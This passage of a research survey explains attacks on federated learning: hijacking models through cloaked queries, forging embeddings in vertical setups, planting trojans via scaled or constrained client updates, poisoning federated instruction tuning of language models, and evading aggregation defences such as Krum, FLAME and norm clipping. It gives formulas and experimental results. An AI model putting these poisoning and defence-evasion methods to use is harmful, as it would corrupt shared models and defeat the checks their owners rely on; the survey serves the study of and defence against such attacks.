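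Under a definition that broad, even an untrained network can be hijacked. The attack of Ghorbel and colleagues, which labels a new input by comparing the model's outputs with those for a few known examples, also worked to some degree on a network with random weights. Since such a network has learned nothing, the attacker's labelled examples must account for much of the attack's success.

The motive is also weaker than in the original attack. A client that can compute cloaks already has a copy of the model, so it could run the cloaked digits through that copy without querying the owner's service. It could also train its own digit reader, which would need one pass per image where HijackFL needs nine. Free computing is therefore a poor reason to use HijackFL. An attacker who wants the owner to take the blame does need answers from the owner's service, but, as with the Camouflager, the cloaks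 needed to demonstrate the hidden task would be evidence of tampering.

### Detecting the attack from queries

A HijackFL attacker produces every update by ordinary training on ordinary data. The attacker computes the cloaks separately, so they don't affect the updates. Any detector that scores updates would therefore have an AUC of exactly 0.5 when comparing the attacker with an honest client holding the same data. No analysis of the final model's weights can reveal the attack either, because the clients would have produced the same model without it.

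The owner can still examine the queries, and Li and colleagues tried two ways to do this. In the first, the owner looks for the pattern in the worked example, where all but one of the cloaked copies land near the reserved class. The owner computes an anchor feature for each original class and measures the distance from each query in a set to each anchor. If exactly one query is far from an anchor and the others are close, the owner treats the set as an attack. This check cut the attack's success rate to between 10% and 12% on both networks, which is about as good as guessing.

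However, the check works only if the owner knows which queries belong together. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can submit the copies at different times, and on a real service the copies would arrive among many ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues did not measure clean accuracy with this defence because, they argue, it acts only on sets of cloaked images. Its false alarm rate on real traffic is therefore unknown.

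The second check, Feature Squeezing, comes from research on adversarial examples. It removes some detail from each picture and rejects the query if the model's answer changes by more than a set cut-off. For digits and CIFAR-10 on ResNet-18, the results depended heavily on that cut-off.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.0% | 92.75% |
| Strict cut-off | 57.4% | 12.2% |
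| Lenient cut-off | 86.4% | 89.3% |

Neither cut-off is much use to an owner, but Li and colleagues tried only these two, and a value between them might do better.

Zheng and colleagues instead built a detector that stores past queries. An attacker who has no copy of the model must send it many slightly different versions of the same image to estimate how to improve an adversarial program. The detector reduces each query to 256 numbers, compares them with those of the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, and flags the account if the average distance falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that about one in 1,000 ordinary queries would raise an alarm.

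The detector was tested on attackers who reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers to grade medical images. It can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, and it raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms. One attacker sent 110,400 queries and set off 1,810 alarms, and would have lost an account for each one. Attackers who first prepared the program on a substitute model needed far fewer queries, and the detector raised 68% to 89% of the possible alarms against them. In the smallest of these attacks, 4,680 queries set off 73 to 78 alarms.

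HijackFL does all its optimisation on the attacker's own copy, so the long runs of near-identical trial queries never reach the owner. But its ordinary queries may still resemble one another. A digit task uses only nine cloaks, and each cloak supplies half of every pixel in the images that carry it. After a few hundred digits, a detector that remembers past queries would have received each cloak many times. It is not known whether the detector would flag them. Li and colleagues did not try a detector of this kind, and Zheng and colleagues did not test theirs against an adaptive attacker, who could spread the queries over several accounts.

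An owner could also try to make the model less useful for other tasks. Ghorbel and colleagues tested this against their own attack, with mixed results. When they cut a face-reading network to a tenth of its width, the attack's accuracy at identifying people from the network's scores fell from 23% to 14%, with almost no loss on the original task. In another test, shrinking the network did not weaken the attack. Training an emotion recogniser to unlearn identities lowered its accuracy on emotions from 94% to 67%, while the attack's accuracy rose slightly, from 29% to 33%.

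The results on timing suggest an easier defense, which is for the owner to train the model further after the last federated round without sending out new copies. Old cloaks might then stop working. No one seems to have tested this, and it would not help where federated training continues throughout deployment, since the attacker could keep computing new cloaks.

### When parties hold different features of the same records

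Everything so far concerns horizontal federated learning, in which clients hold different examples of the same kind. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank may know a customer's savings and loans, while a finance company knows the same customer's investments. The two companies can train a joint model to decide on loan applications without showing each other their records.

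Each party runs its own network, called the bottom model, on its part of the record and sends the output, a list of numbers called an embedding, to a central server. A top model combines the embeddings into a prediction. The parties must send embeddings for every prediction, even after training ends, so a dishonest party can change a prediction by sending a false embedding.

In papers on vertical federated learning, "hijacking" often also means forcing the model to give a chosen answer to its original question, such as approving a loan it should refuse, rather than making it perform a second task. *ADI* (2022) describes inputs that let one party dominate the joint prediction, so that a customer with poor financial records always gets a high credit score.

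*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who behaves honestly throughout training and sees the model's output probabilities. In the replay attack, the attacker records its own embeddings for customers whom the model confidently approved, and later sends one of these embeddings in place of a rejected applicant's. In the generation attack, the attacker builds a new embedding by nudging one number at a time up and down and keeping the changes that favour the desired answer. The default budget was 300 steps, or 600 queries.

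Success depended mainly on how much of the record the attacker held. On two-class problems with tabular or text data, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time once the attacker had more than 30% of the features. On digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which the researchers cut into two pieces, the attacker needed more than half of the image for a considerable success rate. Success also varied with the classes involved. With 30% of each CIFAR-10 image, the attack made the model label horses as deer 87% of the time but aeroplanes as horses only 1% of the time.

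An attacker who also interferes with training can succeed more often and with fewer features. Qiu and colleagues let the attacker add a fixed noise pattern to its embeddings for 1% of the training examples in the desired class, which taught the top model to associate the pattern with that class. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker held half of each image, the success rate rose from nearly 60% to over 90%. In the May 2026 journal version, they highlighted a two-class model on which an attacker with only 10% of the features succeeded almost 90% of the time. An attacker with a fixed 10% of the features did better when many small parties held the rest than when one large party did.

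To poison a chosen class, the attacker has to know which training examples belong to it, and in vertical federated learning only one party holds the labels. He and Chang (2025), in *HASSLE*, showed that an attacker can infer them from a single known example. During training, the server sends each party a gradient that shows how its embedding should change. If the top model has a single layer and C classes, and is still guessing evenly early in training, the gradient for one example is

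−(1 − 1/C) × w_y + (1/C) × (the sum of w_c over all other classes c)

where w_c is the list of weights that connects the attacker's embedding to class c, and y is the true class. With ten classes, the true class has a coefficient of −0.9 and each of the others has +0.1. Gradients for examples of the same class therefore point in nearly the same direction, and the attacker can pick out the examples whose gradients line up with the known one.

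In deeper top models, this signal is unclear at first but becomes clearer as the model learns. The attacker therefore skips the first pass through the data and averages the comparison over several later ones. With three-layer top models, all the examples the attacker picked were correct on the four image datasets, but with five layers and 100 classes, only 42% were correct.

After identifying the examples, the attacker replaces their embeddings with a single adversarial embedding and uses the returned gradients to improve it each round. He and Chang report attack success rates of over 99% on four datasets and 85% on CIFAR-100. This attack alters the top model, unlike those of Qiu and colleagues, in which the attacker behaves honestly during training.

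Inspecting the messages is difficult here too because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, privacy protection usually hides the embeddings at prediction time. The server can't build a trustworthy test set either, because the attacker has to supply part of every record in it. With only two parties, a wrong prediction isn't enough to tell which of them lied.

Qiu and colleagues tested two defences that change the top model instead. Normalising the embeddings, which stops any party from sending unusually large numbers, cut the generation attack's success on a bankruptcy dataset from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features. It did little against attackers with more than half of the features. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, barely affected the attack on two of the tabular datasets. On images it stopped the generation attack only at settings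 that also ruined the model's accuracy. They suggest fixing a central point for each class during training and rejecting embeddings that lie too far from it, but left this for future work.

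## Planting a trojan through client updates

A malicious client can try to plant a trojan by training on doctored examples, such as striped cars labelled "bird", and returning the result as its update. This works poorly on its own because averaging and later honest training weaken the trojan, as they did the poisoned hijacking updates. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame the averaging with model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges the update before sending it. Most attacks since then are designed to make the malicious update less conspicuous or the trojan more durable.

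### Model replacement

The attacker first trains a model X that classifies ordinary photographs correctly but labels striped cars "bird". It then needs X to become the next global model. Write U for the attacker's update and H for the sum of the honest updates in the same round. The averaging formula becomes

X = G(t) + (η/n) × (U + H)

and solving for U gives

U = (n/η) × (X − G(t)) − H

The attacker knows X and G(t) but not H. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, H is close to zero and the attacker can send (n/η) × (X − G(t)), which is its ordinary update multiplied by n/η.

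Suppose there are 50 clients, the server selects five per round, and η is 10. The server then multiplies each update by 10/50 = 0.2, so the attacker multiplies its own update by 5 beforehand. Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the global model and 1.10 in X. If the attacker sends the true difference, 0.10, it moves the global weight by only 0.02. If it sends 0.50, the server scales this down to 0.10, and the weight becomes 1.10. The same happens to every other weight, so the global model becomes X.

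This depends on H being small. If the four honest clients send +0.03, −0.02, +0.01 and −0.02 for that weight, their updates sum to zero and the attacker gets exactly 1.10. If all four send −0.05, they pull the result down to 1.06. The second case is typical of early training, when honest clients are learning common patterns and their updates agree. Near convergence, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and tend to cancel. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the simpler reason that honest clients by then return almost the same model they received. In a 10,000-round word-prediction experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that trojans planted in the earliest rounds faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

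The main image experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and η = 1, so the scaling factor was 100. The triggers were green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of vertically striped walls. The dataset contains only 12 to 30 pictures of each kind, and no honest client received any of them. When the server selected one attacker in a single round, the trojan's success rate rose to almost 100% without reducing clean accuracy. The same attack without scaling failed. The success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-back pictures, so it is weak evidence about striped cars in general.

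The word-prediction experiment had about 80,000 clients, of which the server selected 100 per round. Eight malicious clients were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Without scaling, at least 50 times as many clients would need to poison their data to do as well. The paper is inconsistent about the exact number, giving 400 in one place and 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in another.

Other experiments suggest that scaling can harm the model's accuracy. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling by 5 and by 10 lowered it and raised attack success only slightly. Li and colleagues saw similar damage when they used an enlarged update for hijacking. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' clean accuracy may have held up because they trained X at a low learning rate, which kept it close to the global model.

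### Keeping the update close to honest ones

A scaled update is easy to notice if the server can inspect it. Suppose X is as far from the global model as an honest client's local model is. The attacker's update is then five times as long as an honest one in the example above, and 100 times as long in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

An attacker can keep a scaled update within a server's length limit by restricting how far the attacker's model X moves during training. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) considers a server that limits the length of any update to M. An attacker with scaling factor β trains X to stay within M/β of the global model, so the scaled update is no longer than M. If β is 5, the attacker has to train the whole trojan into X while moving it at most a fifth as far as an honest client may move its model.

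Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed a more general version, called constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker trains on the loss

α × L_class + (1 − α) × L_ano

L_class measures errors on both clean and triggered examples. L_ano measures how abnormal the update would be under the detector the attacker expects, and α balances the two. The attack is adaptive, since the attacker has to know or guess what the server checks.

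An attacker who controls several clients can also split the enlarged update among them. When five of the 100 clients in a round were malicious, Bagdasaryan and colleagues got 50% trojan success in the word predictor with normal-sized updates.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

Several malicious clients can also split the trigger among themselves. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), published in 2020, each malicious client trains on only one piece of a pixel pattern, and the attacker later shows the global model the whole pattern. In the original experiments, this attack was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the whole pattern. Many later attacks built on DBA, which became a standard test for defences.

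Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of this research from November 2026, argue that the comparison was unfair. DBA used four attackers and its baseline used one, so DBA also delivered more poisoned updates. Among 19 studies of coordinated attacks, they found none that compared a split trigger with a whole trigger delivered by the same attackers. They therefore ran the comparison themselves, in 875 training runs. In most of these, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, and the attack used one of three arrangements:

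- one attacker with the whole trigger
- four attackers, each with the whole trigger
- four attackers, each with one piece

Comparing the first arrangement with the second shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the second with the third shows the effect of splitting the trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every measured run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average (the largest gain came from a variant with 14 attackers). Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

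Lian and colleagues also approximated DBA's original setting, in which attackers inject scaled updates one after another. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had injected once, which reproduces the advantage DBA reported. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger scored 22.8 points higher than that single attacker. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so the advantage came mostly from the repeated injections.

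Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a trigger split into one bar in each corner of the image ended 16.6 points ahead of the whole trigger after 100 honest rounds. With DBA's layout, which places four short bars close together near one corner, the split trigger ended 9.6 points behind. Lian and colleagues don't know why, and the corner layout changes both the position of the pieces and the distance between them. They added these tests after seeing their main results, and each comparison uses five random seeds, so I am less sure of the layout effect than of the effect of extra attackers.

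<br>

In the experiments, the attackers also did not need to reassemble the trigger. In models trained on pieces, the most effective single piece worked 86% as well as the whole trigger (the median across models), compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. No model required all four pieces. A defender who tests only the complete pattern could overlook individual pieces that work as triggers.

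### Rare and natural triggers

A trojan lasts longer and needs a smaller update if honest clients' data rarely contradict it. For this reason, *Attack of the Tails* proposed using unusual but genuine inputs. Later experiments used its examples, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck".

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how word rarity affects the size of the update in their word predictor. Making it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes", which is several hundred times rarer in the Reddit posts they used, cut the length to 26.7. A rare target word had the opposite effect. Using "palatable" instead of "delicious" raised the length to 89.5. A trojan is therefore easiest to hide when it pairs a rare trigger with a common target word.

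In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested triggers that look natural but need not be rare. They used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces and trained a hair-colour classifier to label anyone wearing them as black-haired. In a second task, a small blue hat above a stop sign made the model classify the stop sign as a different sign. An attacker could put either trigger in front of a camera without editing any picture.

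Their attack, SABLE, also shapes the update. One term in its loss pushes apart the feature vectors of the same face with and without sunglasses, so the model learns the sunglasses rather than the person. Another penalises distance from the global model. Under Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps the updates most similar to one another, SABLE succeeded 84.5% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 52.1% for ordinary training on the same kind of triggered images. Clean accuracy was lower with SABLE, at 79.5% compared with 89.9% for the simpler attack. Under FLAME, a defence designed against trojans, the two attacks did about equally well, at just under 60%.

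Both attacks used natural triggers, so the comparison tests SABLE's loss function but not the triggers. The setting also favored the attacks. Two of the eight clients were malicious and every client took part in every round, so the experiment didn't test whether the trojan persists through rounds without malicious updates.

### Changing only some weights or layers

An attacker can also choose where in the network to put the trojan. Neurotoxin, an attack by Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), relies on the fact that honest training mostly changes a small share of the weights. The attacker identifies the weights that changed most in the global model during the previous round and puts the trojan in the others, where honest clients are less likely to overwrite it.

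Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, swap layers between a clean model and a trojaned one to see which layers the trojan depends on. Their attack alters only those layers and makes the rest of the update resemble an average of honest ones. In tests with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, it succeeded 96.98% of the time on CIFAR-10 against the FLAME defense, compared with 7.22% for ordinary data poisoning and 3.88% for DBA. Clean accuracy in that test was only 72%, although Foroughi and colleagues found that the attack lowered accuracy only slightly compared with training without it.

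In federated transfer learning, the server trains the feature extractor on public data and freezes it, so clients can train only the layers that turn features into classes. This should make trojans harder to plant, because a client can't teach the extractor to recognise a new trigger. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this restriction, using a trigger that the frozen extractor already responds to. The attacker places the trigger in the part of the image that most influences the model and fills it with a compressed version of the target class's features.

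This attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average, and 96.7% at best, across nine image and text datasets. Some of the six defences tested worked on particular datasets, but none worked on all nine. The attack is close to an adversarial example because it relies largely on a trigger for which the extractor already produces features similar to the target class's. HijackFL's cloaks exploit an unchanged feature extractor in a similar way, but HijackFL also leaves the classifying layer unchanged.

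### How long a trojan lasts

In the example with 50 clients and five selections per round, the server picks a given client once every ten rounds on average, but the gaps vary. The client has a 35% chance of waiting more than ten rounds for its next turn and a 12% chance of waiting more than 20. Honest updates erode the trojan during that time. If an attacker controls three clients, the server selects at least one of them in about 28% of rounds.

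Zhang and colleagues attribute the erosion to weights that the trojan shares with honest training. Each honest round can move those weights away from the attacker's values.

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, instead study the effect of the honest clients' pictures on how long a trojan lasts. Suppose the trojan makes the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. Ordinary car pictures work against it because they resemble the triggered pictures but carry the label "car". Ordinary bird pictures help preserve it because they carry the label the attacker wants. Dai and Li tested this by planting a trojan through model replacement and then removing certain pictures from the honest clients' data. The trojan lasted much longer without the ordinary cars and faded sooner without the birds. Removing other classes made little difference. Their attack, Chameleon, therefore trains the feature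 extractor to represent triggered cars less like other cars and more like birds.

Both papers measure durability by lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker's last update during which the success rate stays above a threshold, usually 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe lifespan as ending when the success rate first drops below the threshold, but their formula, like Dai and Li's, uses the last round above it. The two definitions differ if a trojan fades and then recovers, as some did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

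In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary trojan had a lifespan of 11 rounds, compared with 67 for a Neurotoxin trojan. In a larger test with 100 clients per round, the lifespans were 56 and 154 rounds, even though only 150 of the 300,000 updates in the training run were malicious.

Dai and Li reported trojans that lasted even longer. With the striped-wall trigger on CIFAR-10, the trojan lasted 1,106 rounds when planted with Chameleon and 283 with the best of three earlier attacks. With racing stripes, which vary more in colour and position, it lasted 264 rounds with Chameleon and 70 with the best earlier attack. They also tested a trojan triggered by bicycles on a black background, using CIFAR-100 and different degrees of skew in the clients' data.

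| Attack | Lifespan, mild skew | Moderate skew | Strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 661 rounds | 261 | 393 |
| Anticipate, which allows for future honest updates | 229 | 193 | 137 |
| Neurotoxin | 112 | 230 | 214 |
| Ordinary trojan | 133 | not reported | not reported |

Neurotoxin did worse than the ordinary trojan in the one setting where both appear. Lian and colleagues also got no benefit from their version of Neurotoxin, though they warn that they may not have tuned it as well as its inventors did. A trojan's lifespan also depends on the network, so a lifespan measured in one system is a poor guide to another. When Dai and Li switched from ResNet-18 to the deeper ResNet-34, Neurotoxin's lifespan at a 40% threshold fell from 221 rounds to 7, while Chameleon's fell from 1,120 to 567.

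These figures were also measured after long periods of poisoning. Before Chameleon's 1,106 rounds began, the attacker had controlled a client in each of 230 consecutive rounds. A single client in the 50-client example would need about 2,300 rounds to be selected 230 times. Zhang and colleagues' Reddit simulation had 8,000 devices and selected ten per round, so each device would wait 800 rounds on average between turns, far longer than Neurotoxin's 67 rounds. Durable trojans are a greater threat when the attacker controls many devices or gets a turn shortly before the owner releases the model.

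Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 don't report testing whether the trojan lasts through a period of purely honest training after the attack, so their success rates may depend on the attacker still taking part.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

There is less evidence on language models. *FedGraph* (October 2026), a paper on defending these models, described the effect of trojans on federated fine-tuning as underexplored. In federated fine-tuning, clients usually leave the original model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. The server then averages the clients' adapters.

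Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a case with no malicious clients. An outsider publishes poisoned text, and clients unknowingly train on it. Ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two open models from 2023, to answer factual questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf".

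With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread across all the clients, the trojans succeeded 93% to more than 99% of the time. Even 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%. No client had to enlarge its update, because the poisoned examples pushed every client's adapter in the same direction, and averaging preserves a change that all the clients share. When only one client in ten was affected, with a tenth of its data poisoned, the success rate was below 1%. It rose above 60% with four clients affected. This fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, where one client's unscaled updates failed to outweigh the other clients' updates.

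Zhao and colleagues also tracked how strongly the trojan showed up in the updates. The signal rose quickly, peaked, and then declined because a model that already gives the attacker's answer has little left to learn from poisoned examples. After that, updates from affected clients look much like clean ones, even though the trojan is in place. The experiment can't show how long the trojan would last without the poison, since the clients trained on the same data throughout.

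Adapters may add another weakness. The most common kind, LoRA, represents a change to the model as the product of two small matrices, and some federated systems check and average the two separately. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious client can make each matrix look normal while their product corrupts the model's answers. Their attack has no trigger and degrades or biases the answers generally.

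## Why the server struggles to spot malicious updates

A server that receives each client's update separately can reject those it classifies as malicious, but it never sees the data behind them, so it has to rely on assumptions about how malicious updates differ from honest ones. The best-known defences use five: malicious updates are far from the rest, too large, too alike, separable by clustering, or inconsistent with data the server trusts. An honest client with unusual data can send an update that fits any of these descriptions, and an attacker who knows which one the server uses can often avoid fitting it. HijackFL's attacker sends only honest updates, so there are no malicious updates for these defences to detect.

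### Updates far from the rest

Krum, a rule from 2017, scores every update and uses only the one with the lowest score. If the server receives n updates and expects up to m of them to be malicious, the score of update uᵢ is

score(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖, summing over the n − m − 2 updates closest to uᵢ

where the bars mean straight-line distance (the original rule squares it). An update with close neighbours gets a low score. Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them. Two other rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the clients sent for that weight, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

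All these rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. Suppose five clients train the photograph classifier with only two weights, one for cars in general and one for cars in snow. Clients A, B and C have ordinary photographs. D is honest, but most of its cars are in snow. E is malicious and wants to raise the second weight. With n = 5 and m = 1, Krum adds up each update's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

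| Client | Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | +1.0 | +0.1 | 0.24 |
| B, ordinary | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.37 |
| C, ordinary | +1.1 | +0.1 | 0.32 |
| D, honest, cars in snow | +0.2 | +0.9 | 2.05 |
| E, malicious | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.51 |

Krum uses A's update and ignores the others. If Multi-Krum drops one update, it drops D's and keeps E's. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end drops D's +0.9 for the second weight but keeps E's +0.3. The global model learns little about cars in snow, and the attacker still gets some influence over it.

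### Updates that are too large

Norm clipping, a defence against model replacement, shortens any update longer than a limit S:

u′ = u × min(1, S/‖u‖)

If the server averages five updates, one client can then move the global model by at most S/5 in a round. With S = 1, this limit is 0.2, no matter how much the attacker enlarges its update.

But the limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker who takes part in 20 rounds and always pushes in the same direction can move the model by up to 4, four times the longest update the server accepts. The four honest clients could push back by up to 0.8 per round, but only if their own data contradict the trojan, and attackers choose rare triggers to avoid that. Lowering S slows honest learning as well as the attack. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that one malicious client in 20 was enough to defeat clipping at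 any limit that left the model usable.

### Updates that are too alike, or that form clusters

FoolsGold, from 2018, starts from the opposite idea to Krum's. An attacker with several clients trains them all towards the same goal, so their updates may point in nearly the same direction. FoolsGold measures this by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for updates at right angles, and it gives less weight to clients that closely resemble another client. This doesn't help against a lone attacker, and it works less well when the attacker's clients train on different data. It can also penalise honest clients for having similar data. In the example above, A, B and C have similarities above 0.99 with one another, while the attacker's highest similarity is 0.98.

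FLAME, from 2022, clusters updates by the angles between them and keeps the largest cluster. It then clips those updates to the median length and adds a little random noise to the result. DeepSight, from the same year, measures how strongly each update changes the weights for each output class and how far the client model's predictions differ from the global model's. It then clusters the clients on these measurements.

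Clustering works if honest updates resemble each other and differ from malicious ones. When clients hold skewed data, honest updates also differ from one another. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FLAME, a clustering defence, with four attackers among 20 clients holding skewed data. FLAME caught almost every attacker but also rejected about 32% of honest updates. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 69.8% to 56.8%. The noise FLAME adds may explain part of this drop, because accuracy fell by nearly as much when every client's data had the same distribution.

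### Updates at odds with trusted data

In FLTrust, from 2020, the server gathers a small clean dataset and trains on it each round to produce an update of its own, u₀. Each client gets a trust score

tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

The server rescales every client's update to the length of u₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights. An update that points away from u₀ gets zero weight.

The trust scores depend on what the trusted data contain. Suppose the server in the example has only ordinary photographs and its own update equals A's. The attacker gets a trust score of 0.98, and the honest client with snowy cars gets 0.31.

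The server may also have no clean data. In *BackFed*, a standardised comparison of attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to require such data because doing so contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning. That seems too strict for some systems, since an operator could use public photographs or pay volunteers for theirs. But these data are unlikely to cover the rare cases where a trust score would be most useful.

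### When the server sees only the sum

Every defence above except clipping has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the best-known version, which Google researchers published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and −1 for one weight. The first and second share the number 10, the first and third share 4, and the second and third share 7.

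- The first client sends 2 + 10 − 4 = 8.
- The second sends 3 − 10 + 7 = 0.
- The third sends −1 + 4 − 7 = −4.

The messages add up to 4, the same total as the true updates, but no single message reveals the update inside it. Real systems use very large random numbers and take extra steps to handle clients that drop out.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, point out that secure aggregation disables most published trojan defences but leaves the trojan intact, because the sum of the updates is unchanged. The server can still enforce clipping if each client sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update is within the length limit without revealing the update. The server can also try to repair the global model after each round, but in Fenaux and colleagues' tests this failed as easily as clipping did.

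### BackFed: the same attacks against many defences

Results for a single defence can vary widely between papers. Trojans succeeded against FLAME on CIFAR-10 1.8% of the time on average in tests by Abacha and colleagues, but a fixed-patch trojan succeeded 84.2% of the time in tests by Dao and colleagues. Abacha and colleagues used 20 clients, four of them attackers, and all 20 took part in every round. Dao and colleagues gave an attacker control of ten of 100 clients, had the server sample ten clients per round, and started the attack after the model had converged. The tests also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most.

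Dao and colleagues built BackFed to remove such differences. They also found mistakes in published code. The official code for the A3FL attack allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker once they fixed this. The code for the 3DFed attack contained a faulty version of DeepSight that was bad at catching malicious updates.

In the main experiments, each attack ran for 300 rounds, and the attacker knew nothing about the server's defence. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds. A3FL and IBA optimise both the trigger pattern and the update, and the "rare inputs" attack uses unusual but genuine pictures.

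| Defence | Fixed patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
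| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

Several defences did worse than a plain average against the fixed patch, perhaps because they discarded honest updates that would have gradually removed the trojan. FLAME's rejections support this explanation. In rounds with at least one attacker, only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Rejecting clients at random would have done better, because about 15% of the clients in those rounds were malicious.

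The robust learning rate, which reverses changes to the model that too few clients agree on, looks good in the last row partly because of when Dao and colleagues measured it. The trojan's success still reached 100% at some point in each of these four tests. The researchers also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates to expect in each round, which a real server would not know.

The results also depend on the attack's timing. When all the malicious clients sent enlarged updates in a single round, clipping and the trimmed mean almost completely stopped the fixed-patch trojan, but Krum let it through 75.8% of the time. Krum favours updates that are close to others, and the enlarged updates were close to one another even though they were far from the honest ones.

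IBA's 100% success rate is weaker evidence against the defences than it seems. Its trigger already worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned update, because the pattern acts as an adversarial example. Even a filter that removed every poisoned update would not have stopped that part of the attack.

In Dao and colleagues' figures, a detector called BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17.2%, an exception to their conclusion that A3FL and IBA defeat every detector. BackdoorIndicator caught 93.5% of the malicious updates, but only about one in eight of the updates it flagged was malicious, so it must have rejected most honest updates as well.

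### Hammer and Anvil: attackers who know the defence

The attackers in BackFed didn't adapt to the server. Fenaux and colleagues instead studied an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before sending anything. A real attacker is unlikely to know that much, but the researchers justify the assumption by comparing it to cryptography, where designers assume a very strong adversary so that the result also holds against weaker ones.

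The attacker uses this knowledge differently against each kind of defence. Against a length limit, it sends an update of exactly the permitted length. Against Krum, it starts from the update it would like to send, w_m, and moves it towards the honest average, w_b:

w′ = α × w_m + (1 − α) × w_b

The attacker simulates Krum to find the largest α at which the rule still selects its update. Multi-Metrics combines three measures of distance and keeps the best-scoring 30% of updates. To get past it, the attacker adds the defence's score to its training loss. Scores depend on distances between clients, so the attacker can also make honest clients look worse. A simpler flaw is that Multi-Metrics gives more weight to clients that report more data but cannot verify those reports.

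Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only seven. They expect the other six to fail for similar reasons. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, and counted a defence as broken when attack success reached about 50%. The right-hand columns give the results when the server also fine-tuned the model on clean data to repair it.

| Defence | Attackers needed | Attack success | Attackers needed, with repair | Attack success, with repair |
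|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | More than 8 | 26.9% with 8 |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 94.3% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | More than 8 | 13.7% with 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | More than 8 | 35.5% with 8 |
| Repair alone | 1 | 87.5% | – | – |

Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. An attacker can send a huge update that pulls its group's average to one side, which shifts the median slightly for every weight. These shifts add up over millions of weights.

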